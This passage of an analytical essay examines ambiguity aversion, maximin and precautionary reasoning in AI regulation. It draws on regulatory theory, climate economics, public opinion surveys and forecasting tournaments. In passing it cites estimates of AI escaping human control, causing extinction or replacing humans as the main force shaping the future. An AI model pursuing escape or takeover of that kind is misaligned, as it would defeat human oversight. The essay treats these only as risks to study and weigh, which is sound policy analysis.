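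Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection for pure Knightian uncertainty, because without probabilities there is no risk to be averse to. He accepts that it has some force when the probability is known to lie within a range. For example, maximin might require a regulator to prevent a disaster at any cost even if its probability were between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent. He also thinks that regulators rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty, so the objection has some force in most of their decisions.

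When the range of possible values has known limits, a regulator may not need a special decision rule. Suppose a cybersecurity regulation costs 100 million dollars and its benefits are between 150 million and 5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting wherever in that range the true figure lies. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. In the release example, the method fails only because the break-even probability, 0.99 per cent, falls within the evaluators' range of 0.1 to 5 per cent.

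Sunstein thinks decision theory can't supply the answer in the hardest cases. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting for more information would be imprudent. He says they would help people sleep better, and he accepts that some will prove unnecessary. This attitude is sensible, but he presents it as a judgement, and a regulator who shared it would still have to defend it to the people who pay for the measures.

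### Maximin and estimates of AI risk

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, is more confident. He argues on the legal website Lawfare that AI is a prime example of a technology that justifies a maximin strategy. Its future is uncertain, and by his account most AI experts put the probability of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. (If he means AI Impacts' 2023 survey, his claim fits only the versions of the question for which the median answer was 10 per cent.) He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting for precise figures.

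Tokson may not need maximin. If regulators can rely on the figure of 10 per cent, ordinary expected utility already recommends caution. In the example, release is worth −91 at that probability, and it is still slightly worse than delay at 1 per cent. If regulators cannot rely on the figure, the figure does little to show that the risk is substantial. Tokson could reply that the survey only has to show that extinction is a realistic possibility, as Gardiner's condition requires. But he would still have to meet Rawls's second condition, and he says little about what would be lost through regulation. He accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it prevented outweighed the harms.

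His article is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The two computer scientists consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic:

- by induction from similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents;
- by deduction from a reliable model, as astronomers partly do with asteroid impacts;
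- by personal judgement, backed by a good record of forecasting.

They argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI. Nothing similar enough has happened before, no theory describes how technology and its governance will develop, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among experienced forecasters, the median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter gave figures close to zero.

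A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions reveals almost nothing about their skill with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher.

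Tokson answers that people can estimate the probability of each part of the problem separately, then multiply them. They can look at how AI systems came to exceed human ability at chess and other narrow tasks, how often existing systems pursue goals their designers did not intend, and how often invasive species have driven native ones to extinction. This is a fair reply to the claim that history is no guide, but multiplication also compounds the uncertainty. Suppose the probability of superhuman AI is between 30 and 90 per cent, the probability that it then has the wrong goals is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the probability that this leads to extinction is between 5 and 50 per cent. The probability of extinction by this route is then anywhere from 0.15 to 22.5 per cent.

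So the method produces a wide set of priors, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor found among forecasters. Their evidence supports the first premise of the argument for maximin. They reach the opposite conclusion because they add a premise about legitimacy, that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Therefore, only those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities.

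In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on those who would ignore a risk, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts demand strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. Emergency wards, however, treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing one could be fatal. Price thinks AI risk is like the emergency ward case. As a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights.

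Price's principle also follows from ordinary expected utility, so it does not depend on ambiguity aversion. In the release example, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 10 million if a catastrophe were ten million times as bad as a safe release was good. His dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore largely about values. They worry most about a state restricting people without good reason, while he worries most about a preventable disaster.

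Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. Delay in the release example could never pass this test, because if p is zero, release is worth 10 and delay is worth 0. The test evaluates delay at the bottom of the range of probabilities, whereas maxmin expected utility evaluates release at the top. A commenter on the essay asked whether policies should not also be helpful if the risk is high.

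### Compensation instead of prevention

Uncertainty can also lead to policies other than banning a technology or waiting for better forecasts. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Howell (2024) agrees that the outcomes of generative AI are highly uncertain. Howell infers that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent the unexpected harms, because it presumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has. Since Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns, the report favors rules for particular uses, redress after harm occurs, and arrangements like insurance.

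Under ignorance, a regulator can't use maximin, because she can't compare worst outcomes that she hasn't thought of. Redress, however, doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. If an AI system gives a company's customers wrong tax advice in a way that no tester foresaw, a court can still make somebody pay for the harm.

However, redress requires victims who can claim and a defendant who can pay. It could work for wrong tax advice and perhaps for a large data leak, but not for human extinction. It is also weak against losses that money cannot repair, such as a permanent loss of political freedom. Tokson and Howell can therefore both be right about different harms. Neither policy follows from the uncertainty alone, because the choice depends on whether people could survive, reverse or compensate for the harm.

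### When delay is dangerous too

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction. If so, being cautious about unknown probabilities need not mean delay. Suppose that in the release example, a less careful rival will release a similar model first if the developer waits, but will hold back if the developer releases now. Delay then carries its own probability of catastrophe, q, which is somewhere between 0 and 6 per cent:

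EU(delay) = −1000q

Delay is now worth anything from −60 to 0. The range for release is still −40.5 to 8.99.

| Approach | Value of release | Value of delay | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | −40.5 | −60 | Release |
| Weighted rule, α = 2/3 | −24.0 | −40 | Release |
| Expected utility, every probability in each range equally likely | −15.8 | −30 | Release |
| Maximin | −1000 | −1000 | No preference |

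Maxmin expected utility recommended delay when delay was safe. Now that delay is also risky, it recommends release, even though the developer's attitude to ambiguity and her knowledge of her own model have not changed. Maximin does not favor either option, because both could end in catastrophe.

The advice is also sensitive to the upper limit for q. If that limit were 4 per cent, delay would be worth −40 at worst, and maxmin expected utility would favour delay by half a point. The rule compares the two most pessimistic figures in the developer's ranges, which often have the least evidence behind them.

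Treating the ranges as separate may be a mistake, because both probabilities depend partly on how dangerous models of this type are. If the rival's model is always 1.2 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the developer's, delay is worth −1200p, and release is better at every value of p. The developer then doesn't need a rule about ambiguity, even though she still doesn't know p.

The case for release depends on the assumption that the rival will then hold back. If the rival releases its model anyway, the developer's release adds a second risk. With independent risks of 5 and 6 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10.7 per cent, and release is worth about −98 at worst, compared with −60 for delay. A developer who wants to release therefore has a motive to believe that doing so will stop the rival. The rival can reason the same way about the developer, and both may then release models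 that they would have preferred to see held back.

### What climate economists found

Climate economists have studied this question in more detail than anyone in AI policy. They ask how ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, changes the best level of abatement (cuts in greenhouse gas emissions). Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, found that an ambiguity-averse person may want more abatement or less, depending on the model.

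Heal and Millner explain that ambiguity aversion increases abatement if abatement helps most in the scenarios that are worst overall, because abatement then narrows the gap between good and bad scenarios. If abatement helps least in those scenarios, ambiguity aversion reduces it. The invented figures below show both cases.

| What is unknown | Scenario | Value without abatement | Value with abatement |
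|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from warming | Severe | −20 | −15 |
| Damage from warming | Mild | −2 | −8 |
| Cost of abatement | High | −10 | −14 |
| Cost of abatement | Low | −10 | −4 |

Suppose an ambiguity-neutral person thinks the two scenarios in each pair are equally likely. When the damage is unknown, abatement is worth −11.5 on average and inaction −11, so this person does nothing. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility compares the worst cases and abates, since −15 is better than −20. When the cost is unknown, abatement averages −9 and inaction −10, so the ambiguity-neutral person abates. The maxmin follower does nothing, since the worst case is −10 without abatement and −14 with it.

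A more realistic model shows the same pattern. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary by the publisher KeAi of work by Peixin Liu and colleagues, reports that the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.49 per cent. The figure changes when the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity about one part of the problem.

| Source of ambiguity | Best cut in emissions |
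|---|---|
| None | 51.49% |
| How strongly the climate responds to emissions | 56.93% |
| How much economic damage warming does | 54.11% |
| How much abatement costs | 48.79% |

These differences are modest, and some other economists find even smaller ones. In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, Jensen and Traeger (2022) calculated the social cost of carbon, the value of the damage from emitting one more ton. They used the smooth model, in which the decision-maker gives each prior a weight, and assumed that the climate's response to carbon dioxide was unknown. Raising their measure of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 added less than 4 dollars to the cost. They concluded that governments can base policy on scientists' best-guess probabilities, even if these are only guesses.

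Earlier studies had found much larger effects. Millner and colleagues reported that ambiguity aversion can add a great deal to the value of abatement in some plausible cases. Jensen and Traeger attribute the difference largely to the fact that future governments in their model observe the temperature, learn how sensitive the climate is and change their policies, whereas other studies had fixed the policy in advance. In their model too, ambiguity aversion added almost 150 per cent to the social cost of carbon when carbon dioxide levels and uncertainty were very high, far from the best policy. They note that the model leaves out "fat tails", which are unusually high probabilities of extreme warming, and that including these might increase the effect.

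The dangers that economists include in a model can matter more than the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, found that possible tipping points, where the climate system changes abruptly, raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 per cent. In a later version (2016), they found that aversion to ambiguity about these tipping points raised the tax only slightly.

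The climate results support the conclusion that an adviser on AI has to ask which quantity is unknown before she can tell whether ambiguity aversion favours delay. It may favour delay if the danger of the AI model is unknown, but it may count against delay if the danger of waiting is unknown. The small effects found for climate do not carry over to AI as easily. The governments in Jensen and Traeger's model have decades to watch the temperature and respond, whereas an AI developer may have weeks, and a catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

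### Where the meaning changes

The word "ambiguity" allows a much shorter argument for precaution:

1. People contest the risk of releasing this model.
2. A contested risk is ambiguous.
3. Ambiguity warrants caution.
4. Developers should therefore be cautious about releasing the model.

The meaning of "ambiguous" changes between the second premise and the third. The second is true by definition if the word has its governance meaning, where people hold different legitimate views about what a risk means or whether it is tolerable. The third is plausible only if the word refers to unknown probabilities, and even then it needs Rawls's other conditions or something like them. Governance writers don't accept the third premise in their own sense of the word, since they recommend precaution for uncertainty and dialogue for ambiguity.

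Parties A and B agree on the probability of a catastrophe, but they contest the risk because B thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as A does. Under maxmin expected utility, A should therefore release the model and B should delay it, just as under ordinary expected utility. So an official who says that the ambiguity warrants caution is siding with B about how bad a catastrophe would be.

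The official could make the argument consistent in two ways. She could use "ambiguous" to mean unknown probabilities throughout, but she would then have to show that people contest the probability rather than the values, and that delay has the better worst case. Or she could use the governance meaning throughout and defend the claim that when people disagree about how bad a harm is, society should follow those who think it worst. This principle is demanding because it gives a veto to whoever has the most extreme values. It may also fail to identify a cautious option. If patients regard the loss of a medical breakthrough as a catastrophe, they and B will each accuse the other of recklessness.

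### "It is all values"

The same confusion can lead people to reject precaution when they should not:

1. The risk of this model is ambiguous.
2. Ambiguity is a disagreement about values.
3. A disagreement about values is not evidence of danger.
4. The ambiguity is therefore no reason for precaution.

Here the first premise may be true because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, but the second is true only of ambiguity in the governance sense. In the original release example, everyone agreed on the values, so someone who dismissed the dispute as "all values" would ignore a possible 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

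This mistake is easy to make about AI because people who disagree about its risks often disagree about much else. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, which found that many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview. A worldview includes beliefs about facts, such as how quickly technology usually changes society or how well institutions cope with surprises. Two people with the same values can differ about these facts, and at least one of them will turn out to be wrong.

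The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Although a disagreement about values is not evidence of danger, people can have reasons for precaution other than evidence that a danger is likely.

### Consent, irreversibility and fairness

Party C objected that nobody had asked the people exposed to the risk. This objection supports the precaution of holding the model back until those people or their representatives have agreed.

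Consent can also count against precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about controversial beliefs protects people from restrictions they could reasonably reject, such as a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download, while C's principle protects them from dangers they could reasonably reject. Someone who cares about consent has to explain why permission matters more in one case than in the other. C's best answer may be that a ban can be lifted, while a catastrophe may be permanent.

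That answer depends on irreversibility, which can justify waiting even when people agree on the probabilities. Suppose p is 0.5 per cent, and a society now shares A's values but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance it will adopt B's values within a year. If it waits, it loses benefits worth 1. For simplicity, assume both sets of values use the same scale and the society judges the decision by the values it will hold at the end of the year.

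Release now: 0.95 × 4.95 + 0.05 × (−40.05) = 2.70

Wait, then release only if it still holds A's values: 0.95 × 4.95 − 1 = 3.70

Releasing now has a positive value, but waiting has a higher one, entirely because it keeps the decision open. If the society could withdraw the model before it did any harm, releasing now would be better. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the argument for waiting is strongest for models that a developer publishes in full.

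Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies while the society thinks about its values does not benefit from a later release. Sunstein makes a similar point about regulators who postpone a decision so that they can gather data. In principle they should compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but the lack of information that makes them want to wait usually prevents them from making that comparison.

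Fairness is a further reason for precaution. In the release example, the developer and its customers might receive most of the benefit of 10, while everyone shares the risk of losing 1000. B and C may both find this unfair, whatever they think about ambiguity. But an unfair distribution does not automatically call for delay, because the developer could compensate the people at risk or give them a share of the profits. Restrictions can be unfair too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a limit on openly released models would fall mainly on the people and companies that benefit from them.

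| Reason for precaution | Measures it supports | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A severe harm has an unknown probability | Testing, limits on access | Evidence that the probability is low enough |
| The people at risk have not agreed | A vote or another form of approval | Their agreement |
| The decision is irreversible, and people's values may change | A staged release, keeping the weights private | A way to undo the release before it does harm |
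| The risks and benefits fall on different people | Compensation, sharing the benefits | A fairer distribution |

An official who says only that a risk is "ambiguous" does not say which of these reasons applies. She may then order more tests when the people at risk wanted a vote, or hold a vote when nobody has tested the model.

### The evidence dilemma and GPT-6 Astra

The *International AI Safety Report*, which an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI may advance so quickly that policymakers have to act before they have strong evidence of a risk. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, the harm may occur before they are ready.

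Enough evidence would end the dilemma for a single decision-maker, though how much is enough depends on how she compares the two mistakes. Despite what the name suggests, better evidence might not end it for a government. It could leave A and B certain of opposite conclusions, and a government that had promised to wait for it would still have to choose between them.

A recent case involved both problems in turn. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

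"Cannot rule out" literally means only that the probability is above zero, which is true of most things. The statement carried weight because the company had access to the model and the capability in question was severe. It described ambiguity about probabilities, specifically how likely the model was to have the capability, not how likely anyone was to use it for an attack. A temporary pause came reasonably close to meeting Rawls's conditions, because the possible harm was severe and a short delay to internal work probably did little harm to society. The case for a long delay would have been weaker, since defenders might also have used the model to find and repair flaws in their software.

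The doubt about capability was soon resolved. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the more worrying possibility when it classified Astra as its first model at the critical level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began to release the model to selected customers, with safeguards that refuse advanced cyber requests. The classification gave an answer to people who objected only because the capability was unknown, but those who thought that no company should decide alone how much of this danger the public must accept had as much reason to object as before.

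## When objections to AI are put down to ambiguity aversion

A defender of AI can answer an objection, or can explain it away as fear of the unknown. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum does the second with the worries of the American public. The writer starts from a 2023 survey in which more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Noting that people have also been suspicious of nuclear power and genetic engineering, the writer suggests two biases as the cause. One is status quo bias, which makes people overvalue what they already have. The other is uncertainty avoidance, which is stronger in some countries than in others. In full, the argument would run as follows:

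1. Many people are worried about AI.
2. People dislike options whose odds they do not know.
3. This dislike explains their worry.
4. The dislike is a bias.
5. A worry that comes from a bias can be discounted.

The writer makes roughly the first four claims, but not the fifth, in a post that recommends setting extinction aside and dealing with harms people can already observe. In reply to a commenter, the writer agreed that armchair psychoanalysis isn't useful but maintained that it helps to know the biases of a whole population.

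The fourth claim is disputed, as the arguments over Ellsberg's urn show. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found that explaining the problem more fully to laboratory subjects moved their choices towards ambiguity aversion, which would be surprising if the aversion were a simple mistake. But the argument also needs the third claim, which has had less attention.

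That claim treats several attitudes as one. The writer illustrates uncertainty avoidance by quoting a business professor who says that people choose a risky option over a sure one only if it is much better. This is risk aversion, which would exist even if everyone knew the exact odds. Suppose a town considers letting an AI system redesign its bus timetable. A resident who would keep the old timetable merely because it is the old one shows status quo bias. A resident who turns down a known 30 per cent chance of slower journeys, even though journeys would be faster on average, is risk averse. Only a resident who would accept a 30 per cent chance, but not an unknown chance between 10 and 50 per cent, is ambiguity averse. Of the three, only she would change her mind on learning that the chance was exactly 30 per cent.

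### The reasons people give

The writer's figure comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that has asked the same question every year since 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 31 to 55 per cent. People became more familiar with AI over the same period, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the trend. This is only weak evidence against the diagnosis, though, because people can be used to a technology without knowing the odds of its possible outcomes.

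The answers about jobs are more telling. In 2026, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and only 14 per cent were not sure. Most of these people thought they knew what would happen, so they were not complaining that nobody could tell.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57 per cent of 5,023 adults surveyed in June 2025 rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. In half of the sample, Pew asked everyone who gave such a rating, 1,515 people, for their main reason in their own words. The table takes its percentages from Pew's *American Trends Panel W173 Science Topline* (2025) and adds what better probabilities could do for each reason. An answer could count under more than one heading.

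| Reason | Share | What better probabilities could settle | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | How much skill people lose | Whether convenience is worth the loss |
| False or unreliable information | 18% | How often people are deceived | Little, if all agree on what is false |
| Human control of AI | 17% | How likely AI is to escape control | Who should hold the control |
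| Scams, hacking and other bad uses | 11% | How common they will be | How much crime to accept for the benefits |
| Job loss | 9% | How many jobs will go | Who should bear the cost |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | How reliable the systems are | How much power companies should have |
| Unknown interaction with AI | 2% | Probably most of it | Little |
| Inequality | 2% | How large the gap will be | What gap is fair |

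The answers closest to ambiguity aversion came from the 2 per cent who cited unknown interaction and the 6 per cent, counted under distrust, who called AI unproven. Together they make up 8 per cent at most. Some answers under other headings may also reflect doubt about the odds. For example, a man in his sixties whom Pew quotes on human control was also worried about unforeseen outcomes, fearing that AI would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes (both positive and negative)".

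Better evidence could change many of the other concerns, but that does not make them ambiguity aversion. A woman who thinks AI will probably take her job has an estimate, and ordinary expected utility is enough to justify her worry. Better figures might calm her or show that she was too optimistic.

Someone who sees a high chance of catastrophe from AI can also oppose it without minding unknown odds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's average estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, though this audience was self-selected and does not represent the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a notable share of Pew's written answers mentioned the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An estimate taken from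 a film may well be too high, but that would be a mistaken belief about the odds, which evidence could correct.

Which reasons people give most often depends on the question. Job loss came up in only 9 per cent of the answers Pew received, but it was the dominant theme by a wide margin in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, which asked how AI would change things in the next five years.

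Some people also seem to worry on behalf of others. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 56 per cent of voters thought AI mostly hurt job creation in the United States and 21 per cent thought it helped. For their own lives, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. A dislike of gambling with one's own prospects would not produce this gap. The wording of the questions may account for part of the gap, because Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports another poll, taken shortly before, in which 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

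### Objections to a known outcome

Some of Pew's questions in 2025 left almost nothing uncertain. Pew asked 2,505 people to imagine finding out that AI had made a painting they really liked, and 49 per cent said they would like it less. 41 per cent said they would feel worse about a helpful customer service experience if the representative turned out to be a chatbot, and 71 per cent said they would think less of a political candidate who had used AI to write a speech they liked. The speech is the least clear case, because a voter might take the use of AI as evidence about the candidate's honesty. There are no unknown odds in the painting case, so the objection has to be about what people value in art.

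Many people also wanted AI to play no role at all in some activities. Pew Research Center found that 60 per cent felt this way about decisions on how to govern the country, and 73 per cent about advising people on their faith in God. More precise information about how often AI gives bad religious advice would be unlikely to change many of their minds.

None of the reasons in the table is about consent, but Pew's question about control comes close. In 2025, 61 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 per cent a year earlier, and 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. Consent is a practical matter at work. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. If one of them objects that nobody asked her, showing that the software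 is accurate does not answer her objection.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

People's stated reasons can't establish whether their objections to AI come from ambiguity aversion, because people don't always know why they object. Someone may mention jobs when she is bothered by not knowing how many will be lost. To find out, researchers could describe the same AI system to three groups and vary only the stated chance of a serious accident in its first year.

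| Group | Stated chance of an accident | What a comparison with the first group would show |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | |
| Second | Between 1 and 5% | Whether opposition depends on the odds being unknown |
| Third | 1% | Whether opposition depends on how high the odds are |

Suppose 50 per cent of the first group opposed the system, 54 per cent of the second and 40 per cent of the third. Giving an exact figure would then remove only 4 of the second group's 54 points of opposition, and making the system safer would remove another 10. The remaining 40 points, most of the opposition, would have some other source. The researchers should also ask the second group for a best guess, because someone who reads "between 1 and 5 per cent" as "probably 5" is pessimistic rather than ambiguity averse. Using separate groups may make the effect of the range look small, because laboratory subjects mind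 unknown odds more when they see known odds alongside them.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on opposition to AI or support for AI policy. The nearest one measures whether people use AI. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people online a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket worth 35 coins, chosen by an AI system using their personal data. Those who chose the AI basket might later lose 30 coins. Some people knew the chance of this was 30 per cent, and others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. For some the loss would come from a leak of their data to a seller's pricing algorithm, and for others from a lottery unrelated to privacy.

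With a 30 per cent chance of loss, the AI basket was worth an average of 26 coins (35 − 0.3 × 30). Even at 50 per cent, it was worth 20, the same as the standard basket, so someone who followed maxmin expected utility and cared only about coins had no reason to refuse it.

| Cause of the possible loss | Chose AI, chance of 30% | Chose AI, chance of 10 to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | About 50% | 56% |
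| Leak of preferences, such as attitude to risk | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of gender, age and income range | About 50% | 34% |

People avoided AI only when they faced a possible leak and were given a range instead of exact odds. They did not avoid it when the range applied to a lottery loss, or when they knew the odds of a leak. So unknown odds may strengthen an objection that people already have, rather than being the objection. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the range led people to assume a high chance of a leak, and that a feeling of betrayal was then enough to make them avoid AI. With only about 100 people in each condition, the difference between the two kinds of data could be due to chance.

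The experiment also included a label guaranteeing no leak, or no lottery, in a second round. People who had chosen AI bid an average of 17.7 coins for the label, although it could gain them at most 15. They bid almost as much when they knew the odds (17.3) as when they knew only a range (18.3), so they seem to have wanted certainty rather than exact odds.

The results on using AI may not carry over to support for it, since a person can use a chatbot every day and still vote to restrict the company that makes it. But if a range did increase opposition to AI, the natural response would be to narrow the range. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* mentions calls to do this for environmental and medical risks, where more scientific data could make ambiguity aversion matter less to people's policy preferences. Nobody has such data yet for catastrophic risks from AI, and discounting the objectors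 in the meantime would mean blaming them for the lack of evidence.

### Whether the state should share the public's attitude

Citizens differ in their attitudes to ambiguity. Fair Observer's *How ambiguity aversion affects investment choices* reports a study of household finances in which about 58 per cent of respondents were ambiguity averse, 30 per cent were ambiguity seeking and 12 per cent were neutral. This variation weakens the argument that, if objections to AI stem from the public's ambiguity aversion, the state should be ambiguity averse too.

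Suppose these shares hold for a whole country facing the fictional release decision, and everyone accepts the original values of 10 and −1000 and a probability of catastrophe between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent. In the table, α is the weight each group gives to the worst probability, and its values are invented.

| Citizens | Share | α | Probability used | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity averse | 58% | 0.7 | 1.08% | −0.9 |
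| Neutral | 12% | 0.5 | 0.80% | 1.9 |
| Ambiguity seeking | 30% | 0.3 | 0.52% | 4.7 |

The citizens would vote against release by 58 to 42, but the average value of release across all citizens is about 1.1, which favours it. So even when citizens agree on all the evidence and values, the fact that most of them are ambiguity averse doesn't determine what a state that represents them should do. With the original range of 0.1 to 5 per cent, all three groups would choose delay, and the state would not need to know their attitudes.

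A state also makes many more decisions than any one citizen. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* describes an argument about criminal trials. A defendant who dislikes the unknown odds of a jury trial may accept a harsh plea bargain instead. The prosecution cares about its conviction rate over many cases, so it can tolerate not knowing the odds in any one of them. A regulator that approves hundreds of minor AI products is in a similar position, provided its errors do not all run in the same direction. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, it has no overall rate to rely on. The trial example also warns that a party neutral to ambiguity can exploit other people's aversion to it, as the prosecution can to get more severe plea bargains.

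A person who refuses a bet with her own money does not impose her attitude on anyone else, but a state that delays an AI model also delays it for a patient who would gladly have taken the chance. The state owes that patient a better reason than most people's dislike of unknown odds. It might argue that the harm would be irreversible, but that would be a reason for caution whatever the public's attitude to ambiguity.

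### Risks under one's own control

The state has more reason to respect some attitudes to risk than others. In the white paper, Renn argues that experts cannot simply dismiss people's preference for risks under their own control. An expert may know how many people die in cars and in aircraft, but those figures don't show how much it should matter to someone to be the one driving.

The reply is that some of these preferences rest on factual error. A man who drives across a country because he thinks flying is more dangerous is wrong about the danger, and a government that discouraged flying to suit him would probably cause more deaths. If he books a flight after seeing the figures, his preference rested on that error. If he still prefers to drive, he is accepting extra danger in return for control, and experts have no special authority to call that a bad exchange, though other road users may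 object.

In Pew's 2025 survey, 57 per cent of respondents said they would feel more negative about applying for a loan if an AI program decided the outcome. Some of them may overestimate how often such programs make mistakes, and a good record could reassure them. But an applicant who knows that the program makes fewer mistakes than the bank's staff, and still wants to put her case to a person, is not mistaken about the facts.

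## What deliberation can settle in each case

Deliberation, or careful discussion before a decision, can help both the loan applicant who misjudges a program's error rate and the one who wants a person to hear her case, but in different ways.

When a probability is unknown, deliberation lets people pool their evidence and, if the evidence allows, narrow the range of probabilities. Renn (2013), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, describes other aims for disputes about meaning and values. People who interpret a result differently should look for a common understanding, while those who disagree about what is tolerable need a legitimate procedure for making a binding decision. People can accept such a procedure without sharing each other's values.

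### Pooling evidence about a probability

An organiser who wants a probability from a group of experts can proceed roughly as follows:

1. Define the event so exactly that nobody could later dispute whether it happened.
2. Choose experts who know different things.
3. Ask each of them privately for an estimate, a range and reasons.
4. Show everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
5. Ask for revised estimates, and repeat the exchange if people still have something to learn from each other.
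6. Report how far the final answers differ, as well as their average.

This is close to the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds of anonymous feedback so that participants can disagree with prominent colleagues without doing so publicly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, conducted between 2014 and 2024. A forecasting panel instead questions the same people over months or years and scores their answers once the outcomes are known.

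Suppose three evaluators of the fictional AI model put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent. The first has seen the model fail at a dangerous task. The third has seen it succeed at the same task after a small change to the instructions, and the second has seen neither test. After exchanging results, they may all settle on figures between 2 and 5 per cent, because the failed test no longer reassures anyone. But their estimates could also have converged if the first two had deferred to the third. The organiser can tell which happened only by asking what changed their minds.

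Experts who still have little evidence after deliberating should report a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have one on three others. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, which counts only the known star, and its "plausibility" is 4/6, which counts every side that could have one. These are the lowest and highest probabilities in a set of priors. If you then learn that one of the three uncertain sides is blank, the plausibility falls to 3/6, and if you learn that it has a star, the belief rises to 2/6. The range narrows either way, which the midpoint alone would not show.

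### When AI optimists and pessimists talked

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested several times whether discussion narrows disagreement about AI risk. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor experienced forecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

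Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability.

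The Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

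| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
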